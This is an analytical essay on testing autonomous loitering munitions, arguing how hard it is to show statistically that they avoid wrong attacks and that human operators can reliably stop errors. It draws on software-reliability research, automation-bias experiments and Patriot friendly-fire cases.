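A hundred flights past the same parked bus in the same light are closer to one trial than to a hundred. Testers can deal with this by varying the vehicles, routes and weather. Shared errors are harder to deal with in use, because every copy of the munition runs the same software. If one munition mistakes a new model of farm machine for an armoured vehicle, all of them will, and an error rate of 1 in 1,000 could produce a cluster of wrong attacks during a single harvest.

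Decoys are a worse problem for the formula because the enemy chooses them. Suppose a heated metal sheet on a bus frame always attracts the munition, but only one test engagement in 5,000 involved anything similar. The munition could have an excellent average and still fail every time against this decoy. Once the enemy discovered the weakness, its rarity in testing would no longer matter. The enemy could use the decoy to waste munitions, or put it in a village and blame the army for the deaths.

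New terrain breaks the assumption even if the enemy does nothing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment. At the time, engineers could not use results from one environment to calculate reliability in another, because they didn't know how to measure the difference between the two. By this reasoning, 2,995 failure-free engagements over desert do not give the munition's owners a failure rate for farmland. They may have good reasons to expect a similar rate, but those reasons cannot come from the formula.

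Software changes raise the same problem. Suppose the munition attacks a tractor on its 2,000th trial and its engineers retrain the classifier. The first 1,999 trials tested a different classifier, so strictly the count goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempted repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse this could make the program. The only way they saw to regain high confidence was to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. A state under pressure to deploy will be tempted to keep the old trials in the total.

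Some weapons might change after testing without any engineer modifying them. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) describes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error while it operates. This may help the system cope with surprises, but it will soon differ slightly from the version that passed the trials. The Department of Defense excluded reinforcement learning and generative AI from its 2024 manual, which it plans to extend once test procedures for them mature. The hypothetical munition avoids this problem if its owners freeze its software before the trials.

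### What engineers learned about testing software

The case against relying on tests alone is older than modern AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli applied the same probability model to aircraft controls and similar systems. They considered a requirement that software have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Testing a single copy until its first expected failure would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They concluded that nobody could establish such reliability by experiment.

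That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to the munition. Butler and Finelli were writing about failure rates below one in 10 million per hour. If every flight lasts the full 40 minutes and ends in one engagement, one wrong attack in 1,000 engagements is about 1.5 per 1,000 hours. They would have classed that as *low* reliability, which people can measure. Showing it in twelve conditions would be slow and expensive but, unlike the aircraft requirement, not impossible. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, makes a similar distinction. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

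The 1993 research also suggests that finding and fixing faults may not quickly make a weapon safe, even at modest levels of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini studied test data from a command and control system whose engineers tried to repair it after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the ones that remain are increasingly hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

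The state could also use two classifiers and let the munition attack only when they agree. If each mistook a bus for a tank once in 1,000 times, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong only once in a million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested whether mistakes are unrelated, using 27 separately written versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been unrelated. Littlewood and Strigini suggest one reason is that some inputs are difficult, so a version is more likely to fail where another has failed. A bus under camouflage netting, for example, might be hard to identify with either a heat sensor or a camera. Two classifiers are still likely to be better than one, but the state would have to measure how much better.

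Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a clean record should lead someone to expect. They start from almost complete ignorance about a program and observe it for a period *t*₀ without a failure. The probability that it will then run for a further period *t* without a failure is

*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. So 2,995 engagements without a wrong attack would justify only 50% confidence that the next 2,995 would also be free of wrong attacks. This is consistent with the 95% figure, because a munition with a wrong-attack rate below 1 in 1,000 could still be expected to make some wrong attacks if an army used thousands of them.

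### Ways to make the proof easier

Supporters of deployment can answer these numbers in several ways, most obviously with simulation. If a computer took one second to simulate a flight, it could run all 35,940 trials in about ten hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very extensive testing feasible. They add that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulated environment is accurate and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted.

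This limits what simulation can prove by itself. Even if the munition makes no wrong attacks in a million simulated engagements, its real failure rate could still be as high as the rate at which the simulation misses wrong attacks that would really happen. To show by statistics alone that such misses occur less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers would need to match 2,995 real engagements with simulated ones, which is the number of real engagements they were trying to avoid. They therefore need other grounds for trusting the simulation. Engineers understand the physics of heat and infrared sensors fairly well, so they could run the munition's real processor and software on simulated sensor signals and concentrate live trials on the parts of the model they trust least. This seems a reasonable way to reduce the number of flights, though nobody can calculate exactly by how many.

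Prior evidence may help in a similar way. If the manufacturer's five earlier munitions all met the required standard, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, again starting from ignorance, puts the probability that the next one will also meet it at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 6/7 or about 86%. Even this is probably too high, because the formula treats the new munition as the same kind of product as the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good way to measure similarity for software. An engineer might also prove mathematically that the munition's code never permits an attack outside the box, but the proof would rely on a description of the navigation system that may not match the real one. Combining tests, experience and proofs gives more confidence than any of them alone, although the two authors expected the gain to be modest.

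Narrower operating conditions look more promising. If the state approved the munition only for open desert in clear weather, by day and by night, it would have to test two conditions instead of twelve, which would take 5,990 trials, or about 20 months at ten flights a day. A narrower approval can also reduce harm directly. In the earlier example, more than half of the attacks were wrong when there were 100 civilian vehicles for every armoured one. With equal numbers, only about 1% would be wrong, and in an area with no civilian vehicles this source of error would disappear. Choosing an area with fewer civilian vehicles could therefore save more lives than years of work on the classifier.

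The restriction only works if someone can tell whether the desert is still empty and the weather still clear, and is willing to cancel the mission if either changes. It also makes the weapon less useful. An army that paid for a munition to fight near towns may not want one it can use only in the desert, and its enemy may move into the towns because the weapon can't be used there.

The state could instead accept a higher failure rate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 in all twelve conditions takes 3,588 trials, slightly less than a year at ten a day. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because protection from the enemy may depend on more sophisticated and therefore riskier technology. In 2011 they suggested that some systems could initially operate under less stringent requirements, if people openly treated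 this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can establish, because they think the limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing someone can afford.

Lawyers have proposed a standard with no numerical threshold. Hua supports Alan Schuller's test of whether it is "reasonably predictable" that a learning weapon will comply with IHL, and would also require its makers to optimise that predictability where they can. The word "reasonably" allows for differences between weapons and missions, but it does not specify whether 299 trials without a failure are enough or whether 2,995 are needed. An army that made 1,000 attacks with a munition whose error rate was at the 1 in 100 limit should expect about ten to be wrong. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the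 wrong attacks hit and on what the army would otherwise have used.

### Recent US work on testing

The Pentagon's recent guidance broadly accepts that no single trial can answer this question. Its 2025 guidebook recommends an assurance case, a structured argument that uses evidence from several kinds of test to show that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The guidebook does not claim that its methods guarantee success. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a presentation prepared for the Pentagon's developmental test office, also treats testing as a process that begins early in a system's life rather than as a single event. In *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the office describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as still emerging.

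These documents contain instructions and advice for testers, but no results for particular weapons. According to the manual, each programme should tailor its measures to the system and its mission, which is sensible but means that two weapons can both pass after meeting very different standards. To judge a claim that the munition had passed, an outsider would need to know how many engagements it completed, how many of those were live, how many attacks were wrong, what else was in the area, and whether the tested software is the version the army is about to issue.

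## Can it be shown that the operator is able to stop a wrong attack?

No realistic number of trials can show that a weapon never attacks the wrong object, so an army may rely on the operator to stop the wrong attacks that remain. If operators of the hypothetical loitering munition stopped half of its wrong attacks, a munition that began a wrong attack in 1 of every 500 engagements would complete one in only 1 of every 1,000. Testers would then need to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, which takes 1,497 failure-free trials in each condition instead of 2,995. A state therefore has a practical reason to claim that its operators are good at stopping wrong attacks, and experiments can check that claim up to a point.

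### What the operator needs

The operator can stop a wrong attack only if five things are in place:

- *A warning.* The munition must report that it is about to attack, and the operator must notice.
- *A correct picture.* The display must show enough of the object and its surroundings to reveal the software's mistake.
- *Time.* The operator must be able to look, decide and act before the munition can no longer turn away.
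- *Authority.* The operator must be free to abort without first asking a superior, and without fear of punishment for an abort that turns out to be unnecessary.
- *A working abort.* The command must reach the munition, and the munition must obey it.

If any of the five requirements is not met, the attack goes ahead. If each were met 95% of the time, and the failures were unrelated, the operator would stop only about 77% of wrong attacks. Engineers can test the radio link and the munition's response to a command without an operator, but the other requirements depend at least partly on people and procedures.

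A warning does not always lead to an order to stop firing. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the USS Gettysburg, a US Navy cruiser, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, and that both aviators ejected safely. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes the Navy's inquiry. The crew had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an anti-ship missile, and a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

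### A 12-second warning

The munition's operator would have much less than five minutes. Suppose the warning comes 12 seconds before the last moment the munition can turn away.

| Step | Seconds needed | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| The link carries the picture to the operator and the command back | 2 | 10 |
| The operator notices the warning | 3 | 7 |
| The operator judges whether the object is an armoured vehicle | 5 | 2 |
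| The operator sends the abort command | 1 | 1 |

If every step takes its average time, the operator stops the attack with one second to spare. But if the total time is normally distributed with an average of 11 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the operator would be too late in about 31% of wrong attacks. Testers therefore need to report how much the times vary as well as their average. If jamming added two seconds to the link, the operator would be too late even when every step took its average time.

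In five seconds, an operator can probably tell a bus from a tank in a clear image, but probably can't work out whether the tank's crew is trying to surrender or whether the building next to it is a school with children inside. An operator could therefore pass a test on misidentified vehicles and still have no real chance to stop an attack that would be unlawful for one of those reasons.

A second munition makes the problem much worse. If two warnings arrive together, the operator must deal with one before spending five seconds judging the other and one more second aborting it. The second abort command would arrive after 17 seconds, five seconds too late. Even if the first attack were valid and needed no abort, the second command would be four seconds late. Reading the display faster would not help much, because the operator would have to judge both attacks in about six seconds.

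An operator who can handle the average workload might still miss warnings that come close together. Each warning takes up to nine seconds of the operator's attention, so if each munition gives a warning about once every ten minutes, one person could in theory supervise more than 60 munitions. But with 60 munitions and warnings at random, about a third of the warnings would begin less than four seconds after another one, which is too soon for the operator to handle both. This would fall to about 7% with 12 munitions and 2% with four. Real warnings would probably cluster more, because a column of vehicles could set off several munitions at once. A state that tested an operator with only one munition would therefore have no evidence that the operator could supervise 12.

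Designers could give the operator more time. Enemark suggests slowing a weapon's information processing so that people are less likely to be overwhelmed. The munition might circle for another eight seconds before each attack, which would leave time for a second warning. But the target might drive away, and the enemy would have longer to shoot the munition down. Enemark also describes a "green-light" arrangement, in which the weapon attacks only if a person approves. If the operator ran out of time, the munition would not attack, so the army would lose a target, but nobody in a misidentified bus would die. Under this arrangement, the munition would no longer be autonomous in the sense used here, and it would be useless whenever the enemy jammed the link.

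### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Operators can also fail when they have more time. The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system whose computers track and classify objects in the air. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the battery's radar display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. The system sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, in line with their rules of engagement, and killed both men in the aircraft.

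The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, five times as long as the munition's operator. The inquiry board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The crew could not see the wider airspace because their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they lacked one of the codes for identifying friendly aircraft. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification system also had a fault that the aircraft's crew did not know about.

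The Patriot crew had a warning, the authority to hold fire and perhaps enough time to do so, but their picture of the situation was wrong and they had learned to trust it.

On 2 April two Patriot batteries misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures, although the published summary of the inquiry did not explain how. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database.

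The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. The system had also been poor at telling friend from foe. But a greater role for operators would not have been enough without better preparation. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained for 12 years to focus mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

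The Board also called the Patriot a "substantial success", and Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* gives the Board's count of nine Iraqi missiles apparently shot down. The two friendly aircraft were 18% of the eleven objects shot down, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the same share of engagements an "unacceptable" rate of fratricide. Eleven is a very small sample, and the figure leaves out the wrong engagements that crews prevented, so nobody can calculate from it how often Patriot operators caught the system's mistakes.

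Operators can also cause deaths by distrusting a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An army therefore cannot solve the problem just by teaching operators to doubt the machine.

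### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers can count both kinds of mistake in laboratory experiments. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and chose whether to fire. They did not know that the robot's advice was random. It disagreed with them half the time.

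In the first experiment, with 135 participants at a university, people changed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% initially to 53.8% when it disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they changed their answer in 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and the researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot and 65.1% with a plain machine that displayed its answer as text.

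These numbers are alarming, but the task encouraged people to rely on advice. Participants could not look at the symbol again, so once the robot disagreed they had only a memory of something they had seen for 650 milliseconds. The munition's operator would still have the vehicle on the screen. Participants who gave in had been less sure of their initial answers. In the second experiment they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and if that was true, it made sense to follow it. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend to model real military procedures.

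In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task in which participants could see the evidence themselves. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice could be wrong, and participants could change their answer after receiving it. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested.

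Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The chance of a change after AI advice was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI might make some operators more trusting than no introduction. But some of the advice was correct, so a change of answer was not always a mistake. Participants also averaged 2.65 right answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to want help.

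In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against what they saw, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those are percentages of all trials, including ones where the advice was right. Looking only at trials with wrong advice and adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

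Military training may explain the gap, but the study cannot show this, because West Point selects its students and the public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made many people familiar with AI. The cadets also identified more aircraft correctly during practice (77% against the public's 52%), although the adjusted comparison allowed for that. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, who may be either more or less prone to automation bias than the cadets.

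In the same study, cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did but rejected correct advice about as often (in 44.4% of trials against 45.1%). They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time against 4.6%). That is sensible if the description is accurate, but it means that a munition's good test results could make its operators less likely to question it.

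The experiment did not cover errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine has raised no alarm. The munition's operator could easily make such an error by letting an attack continue if the display identified the target as an armoured vehicle and indicated no uncertainty. Changing an answer after advice also differs from interrupting an attack already under way.

### A test with planted errors

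An army could measure its own operators more directly by running simulated missions in which most of the munition's attacks are valid but testers have planted some wrong ones. The most important result is the catch rate, the share of wrong attacks that the operator stops. Testers must also count the valid attacks that the operator blocks, because an operator who aborted every attack would have a perfect catch rate.

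Suppose operators see 1,000 proposed attacks, of which 20 are wrong. They stop 10 of the 20, a catch rate of 50%, and also block 49 of the 980 valid attacks, or 5%. Of the 941 attacks that go ahead, 10 are wrong, so the share of wrong attacks falls from 2% to about 1.1%. An operator who aborted half of all attacks at random would also stop about 10 wrong ones, but would block about 490 valid ones.

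Twenty errors are too few to establish the catch rate. With 10 out of 20 stopped, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%, so operators might miss nearly three-quarters of wrong attacks or only about a quarter. To fix a catch rate near 50% to within five percentage points either way, testers need

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385 planted errors.

If 2% of proposed attacks are wrong, testers would have to show operators 19,250 proposed attacks to include 385 wrong ones. An operator in a simulator might see 60 an hour, so 40 operators could finish in about eight hours each. This would be far cheaper than flying the munition thousands of times. Testers would need more than 385 wrong attacks, though, because ten errors shown to one person are less informative than ten shown to ten people. If each operator saw ten errors, and results for the same operator had a correlation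 of 0.1, testers would need about 730.

Making one attack in five wrong would reduce the total from 19,250 to 1,925, but it would probably overstate the catch rate for a reliable munition, because operators who meet an error every few minutes learn to look for errors. A 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. At a realistic error rate of 1 in 1,000, testers would need 385,000 proposed attacks, or about 6,400 hours of operators' time. They could spread these over months of routine training, which would also make it harder for operators to guess when someone was testing them.

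Testers should also measure situation awareness, meaning how well operators understand what is happening around the weapon. They could stop an exercise without notice, blank the screen and ask the operator where each munition is, what it is tracking and which civilians are nearby. An operator who can't answer may still be good at catching obvious errors, but would probably struggle with a case the testers had not thought of.

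### How much depends on the operator

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a different measure. They wanted to know how much of what a weapon does comes from the person and how much from the machine. Let *Y* be the machine's classification of an object, and *Z* what finally happens, which is either an attack or no attack. The operator's share of responsibility is

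Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *H*(*Z*) is an observer's uncertainty about whether an attack will happen, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains after the observer learns the machine's classification. The score is 0 if the classification is enough to predict every attack, in which case the operator adds nothing, and 1 if the classification does not help predict attacks at all.

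Douer and Meyer applied this to a simplified weapon whose operator is rational and knows how accurate the machine is. The operator's share depends mainly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from things that resemble targets. When the machine is more than twice as good at this as the operator, the operator's share falls below 20%, because a rational operator mostly follows the better machine. When the two are equally good and both fairly accurate, the share is between 40% and 60%. It can also rise when the operator and the machine's designers disagree about how serious a mistake would be, since the operator then has a reason to overrule even a better machine.

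They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and may expose people to blame for outcomes they hardly influenced. Dennis White, an Air Force veteran and the father of the pilot killed in the F/A-18 shoot-down, seems to have felt something similar. He said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible for his son's death.

The score measures the operator's influence, whether good or bad. For example, a munition might examine 1,000 vehicles, classify 200 as armoured, four of them wrongly, and attack all 200 unless the operator aborts. An operator who never aborts scores 0. One who stops only the four wrong attacks, which is the best possible performance, scores only about 0.04. One who tosses a coin before each attack scores about 0.43. Douer and Meyer's weapon example rules out coin-tossing because it assumes a rational operator, but an army testing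 real people can't assume this. A high score is therefore not evidence of control unless the catch rate is also high. A low score may mean that the operator is passive or that the machine made few mistakes.

The model also leaves out time. Douer and Meyer found that an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only veto it could have the same score, because both make the same decision with the same information. With a 12-second warning, however, their positions differ greatly, because the attack goes ahead if the operator who can only veto it is too slow.

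### Mistakes that both the operator and the machine miss

Testers can estimate how often a wrong attack would go ahead by multiplying the munition's error rate by the share of planted errors that operators miss. The estimate is right only if the planted errors resemble the errors that the munition really makes.

Operators may catch real errors less often than planted ones, because an operator who watches through the munition's camera can fail on the same difficult objects as the software. Suppose operators catch 90% of errors when the object is in clear view and only 10% when netting or dust hides it. If testers plant equal numbers of each, operators will catch 50%. But good software rarely fails on objects in clear view, so perhaps 90% of its real errors involve hidden ones. Operators would then catch only 18% of the real errors, and a munition with an error rate of 1 in 500 would complete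 a wrong attack about once in 610 engagements, instead of the once in 1,000 expected from the test.

Displays can make this worse. Patriot operators saw the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. A missile icon contains little that could show an operator that the object is an aircraft. The F/A-18 case suggests that a second crew does not always help much either, since both batteries made the same mistake. Douer and Meyer avoided the problem by assuming that the operator and the machine observe unrelated properties of the object, such as its appearance and its electronic emissions. That assumption fails when both rely on one camera, so their formula could overstate the operator's contribution when applied to weapons.

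Testers can reduce the gap by planting errors that the munition made in trials, with the same images and confidence scores on the display. This would be more informative than inventing errors, although a munition that passed its trials will have made few errors to use. The army could also give the operator another source of information, such as a second drone that views the vehicle from a different angle or a report from troops nearby, but checking it takes time and the operator in the example has one second to spare.

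### From the laboratory to combat

Participants in these experiments sat at a computer or in a laboratory and were in no danger. It is hard to say whether they would do better or worse in a war. Fear and exhaustion would probably make operators slower and more dependent on the machine, but someone who knows that a real bus may be full of people might look more carefully than a student earning course credit. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, participants were less willing to change their minds when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies, even though the deaths were imaginary.

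Laboratory experiments also leave out the danger of hesitating. A Patriot crew that waits may die if the object really is a missile, and soldiers under fire may need the munition to hit the tank shooting at them. Experiments that penalize wrong attacks but not missed targets would make operators look more cautious than they are likely to be in battle.

Some test findings probably carry over to combat better than others. Whether an operator has time to stop an attack depends on radio links, reaction times and the munition's flight, all of which an army can measure in realistic exercises. There is little reason to expect operators who are too slow in good conditions to be faster in bad ones, so a failed test is strong evidence that they cannot provide the control the state claims. Passing is weaker evidence that they can, because stress, a poor picture or an unfamiliar kind of error could still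 prevent the same operator from stopping a wrong attack in combat.

An army could bring the test closer to combat by planting errors during field exercises, with the operators who will use the munition, a live radio link, long uneventful periods, and an opposing force that tries to deceive them. If operators caught 50% of the planted errors in the simulator and 30% in the field, planners should use the lower figure. They would still have to guess how much further it might fall when the attacks and the danger to the operator were real.

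## Can evidence gathered before deployment hold in battle?

If the hypothetical loitering munition and its operators pass all their trials, the results will still cover only one version of the software, the crews who took part, and soldiers playing the enemy. One objection to the evidence requirement is that such results can never prove human control, because control depends on how people use a weapon, software and enemy tactics change after approval, and there is no agreement on how much control is "meaningful". If this objection is right, requiring proof amounts to banning the weapons.

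The objection is partly about the word "proof". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that evidence rarely proves a claim with certainty, but gives people a reason to believe it that later information may override. Armies accept new pilots on this kind of evidence, without any guarantee of how they will perform in their first battle. Supporters of the evidence requirement can accept the same standard, but they still have to explain why peacetime trials would be a good guide to what happens in war.

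### One munition, two commanders

Imagine that two commanders receive identical munitions. One sends a drone over a 5 km target box an hour before launch and finds no civilians. The other draws the box on a three-day-old map, made before several hundred refugees camped in the area. Only the first commander has a fair idea of what the munition might hit, although both munitions have the same test record. Testing the weapon alone therefore cannot show whether a commander knows what it might hit. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* similarly argues that people can predict what an autonomous weapon will do only if they understand both the weapon and its surroundings.

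Approval could cover the munition together with its operating conditions, crew training and the rules for its commanders. The Royal Navy already certifies people as well as equipment. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2025), in *Operating itself safely*, use the example of a handgun. Certificates for its design and maintenance show that it is "safe to operate", and training shows that the soldier who decides when to pull the trigger can "operate safely". If software inside the weapon makes that decision, the two assessments overlap, so they propose a third certificate, for a weapon that is "safe to operate itself safely".

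*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) divides the safety argument differently. The manufacturer of a fleet of driverless factory robots argues that they are acceptably safe for their intended use, and the company that runs them argues the same for its own building. For the munition, the manufacturer would make the argument for open desert, and the army would add one for its own crews and procedures.

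This reply works only if commanders follow the rules. An army approves a type of munition once, and its commanders may then use it thousands of times. Software can enforce some of the conditions, for example by refusing to launch if the box lies outside an approved region, but it can't check whether a commander's information about refugees is out of date. A commander who is about to lose a company of soldiers may launch anyway.

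The evidence therefore supports the claim that people can control the munition's attacks if they use it as approved. This is weaker than a promise of control in every attack, but exercises could still show it to be false. If commanders regularly misjudge what is in the box during exercises, the army has good reason not to deploy the munition.

### Changes after approval

By the time the munition reaches a war, engineers may have updated its classifier, experienced operators may have left, and the enemy may have learned to disguise its tanks as harvesters. Weapons that keep learning in use are even harder to assess before deployment. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* notes that an enemy could use camouflage or electronic warfare to distort what such a weapon observes, and so influence how it adapts.

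An army can re-test a weapon after changes. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes a system's assurance case as a document to which its owners keep adding evidence from use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes that the document state which changes or observations require the owners to restrict the system or validate it again. For the munition, these might include any change to the classifier, a new type of enemy vehicle, and operators who have not trained for six months.

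Re-testing is too slow for some of these changes. Full trials for the desert alone would take about 20 months, while an enemy could build a new decoy in an afternoon. Engineers could speed up re-testing by replaying recorded sensor data through the new software, which takes hours, and flying only a small sample of new trials. This should catch most cases where an update has broken something that used to work, but the old recordings won't contain the new decoy.

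A strict rule on re-testing could also discourage the army from repairing known faults, if every repair cancels the approval. To prevent this, approval would need to lapse when someone discovers a serious fault, whether or not anyone repairs it. The army would then have to stop using the munition during a war, or restrict it to areas where the fault matters less.

Weapons that keep learning during use need a stricter rule, because nobody decides when they change. Before each period of use, reviewers would have to consider both what the weapon does now and everything it could learn to do before the next review. This is probably impossible unless the designers limit what the weapon can learn, so freezing the software before the trials remains the safer choice.

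### Setting the threshold in advance

Until someone defines how much control is enough, the army can call any trial result adequate and critics can call any result inadequate. Setting the threshold before the first trial would stop the state from lowering the standard after bad results and make it harder for critics to raise it after good ones. For example, the state could announce that it will approve the munition only if wrong attacks occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements in every approved condition, and if commanders' written predictions of its behaviour are right at least 95% of the time.

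A threshold can also vary with the mission. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* proposes that states agree beforehand on "if-then" rules that set the level of human control. If a weapon attacks a target that people have already found and mapped, a human may only need to approve the attack. The same applies when a weapon looks for targets in a structured setting, if a human has confirmed that no civilians are there.

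Agreement on such rules may be hard to reach and may not last. In a report written around 2019, Amoroso and Tamburrini ruled out weapons that need no human involvement after launch. By 2021 they were willing to consider such weapons if the limits on space and time were tight enough. The refinement seems reasonable, but it means that a munition designed to operate within very tight limits would have failed under the earlier rule and might have passed under the later one.

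The state that wants the weapon may also choose the threshold. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects to letting AI developers define acceptable risk for military systems, because they would in effect be deciding how many deaths are acceptable. An army that sets its own threshold has a similar conflict of interest. No such threshold would satisfy people who want a human to approve every attack.

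A demand for proof amounts to a ban if the threshold is certainty or if nobody ever sets one. A modest, public threshold that no existing munition can meet would also keep these weapons out of service, but because of their test results, and a better munition could change the outcome.

### Withdrawing approval

An army could accept that some doubt will remain, and promise to withdraw its approval if experience in the field contradicts the trials. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2024) build this into their method, and accept that full assurance about a system's responses to novel situations is "unattainable". An autonomous system would at first receive only interim accreditation. It would earn full accreditation through a long record of safe use, and could lose it at any time.

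Interim accreditation allows for the limits of testing, but it is hard to reconcile with the evidence requirement, because some of the evidence would come from using the weapon on real people. The two are compatible if interim accreditation already requires strong evidence for a narrow use, such as in empty desert, and the army extends that use only gradually, but not if the army deploys first and looks for evidence later.

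Withdrawal also depends on finding out about mistakes. The munition destroys its own camera when it hits, and if the enemy is jamming the link, nobody sees the final picture. If the army learns of a fraction *d* of wrong attacks, the average number that occur up to and including the first one it learns of is 1/*d*. If it learns of one in five, five wrong attacks will occur on average before anyone has a reason to act, which would take about 500 engagements if one in 100 is a wrong attack. If it learned of half, the average would fall to two. Better reporting could therefore prevent some deaths even if the munition never improved.

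Recent evidence from the United States is not encouraging. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general also found that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

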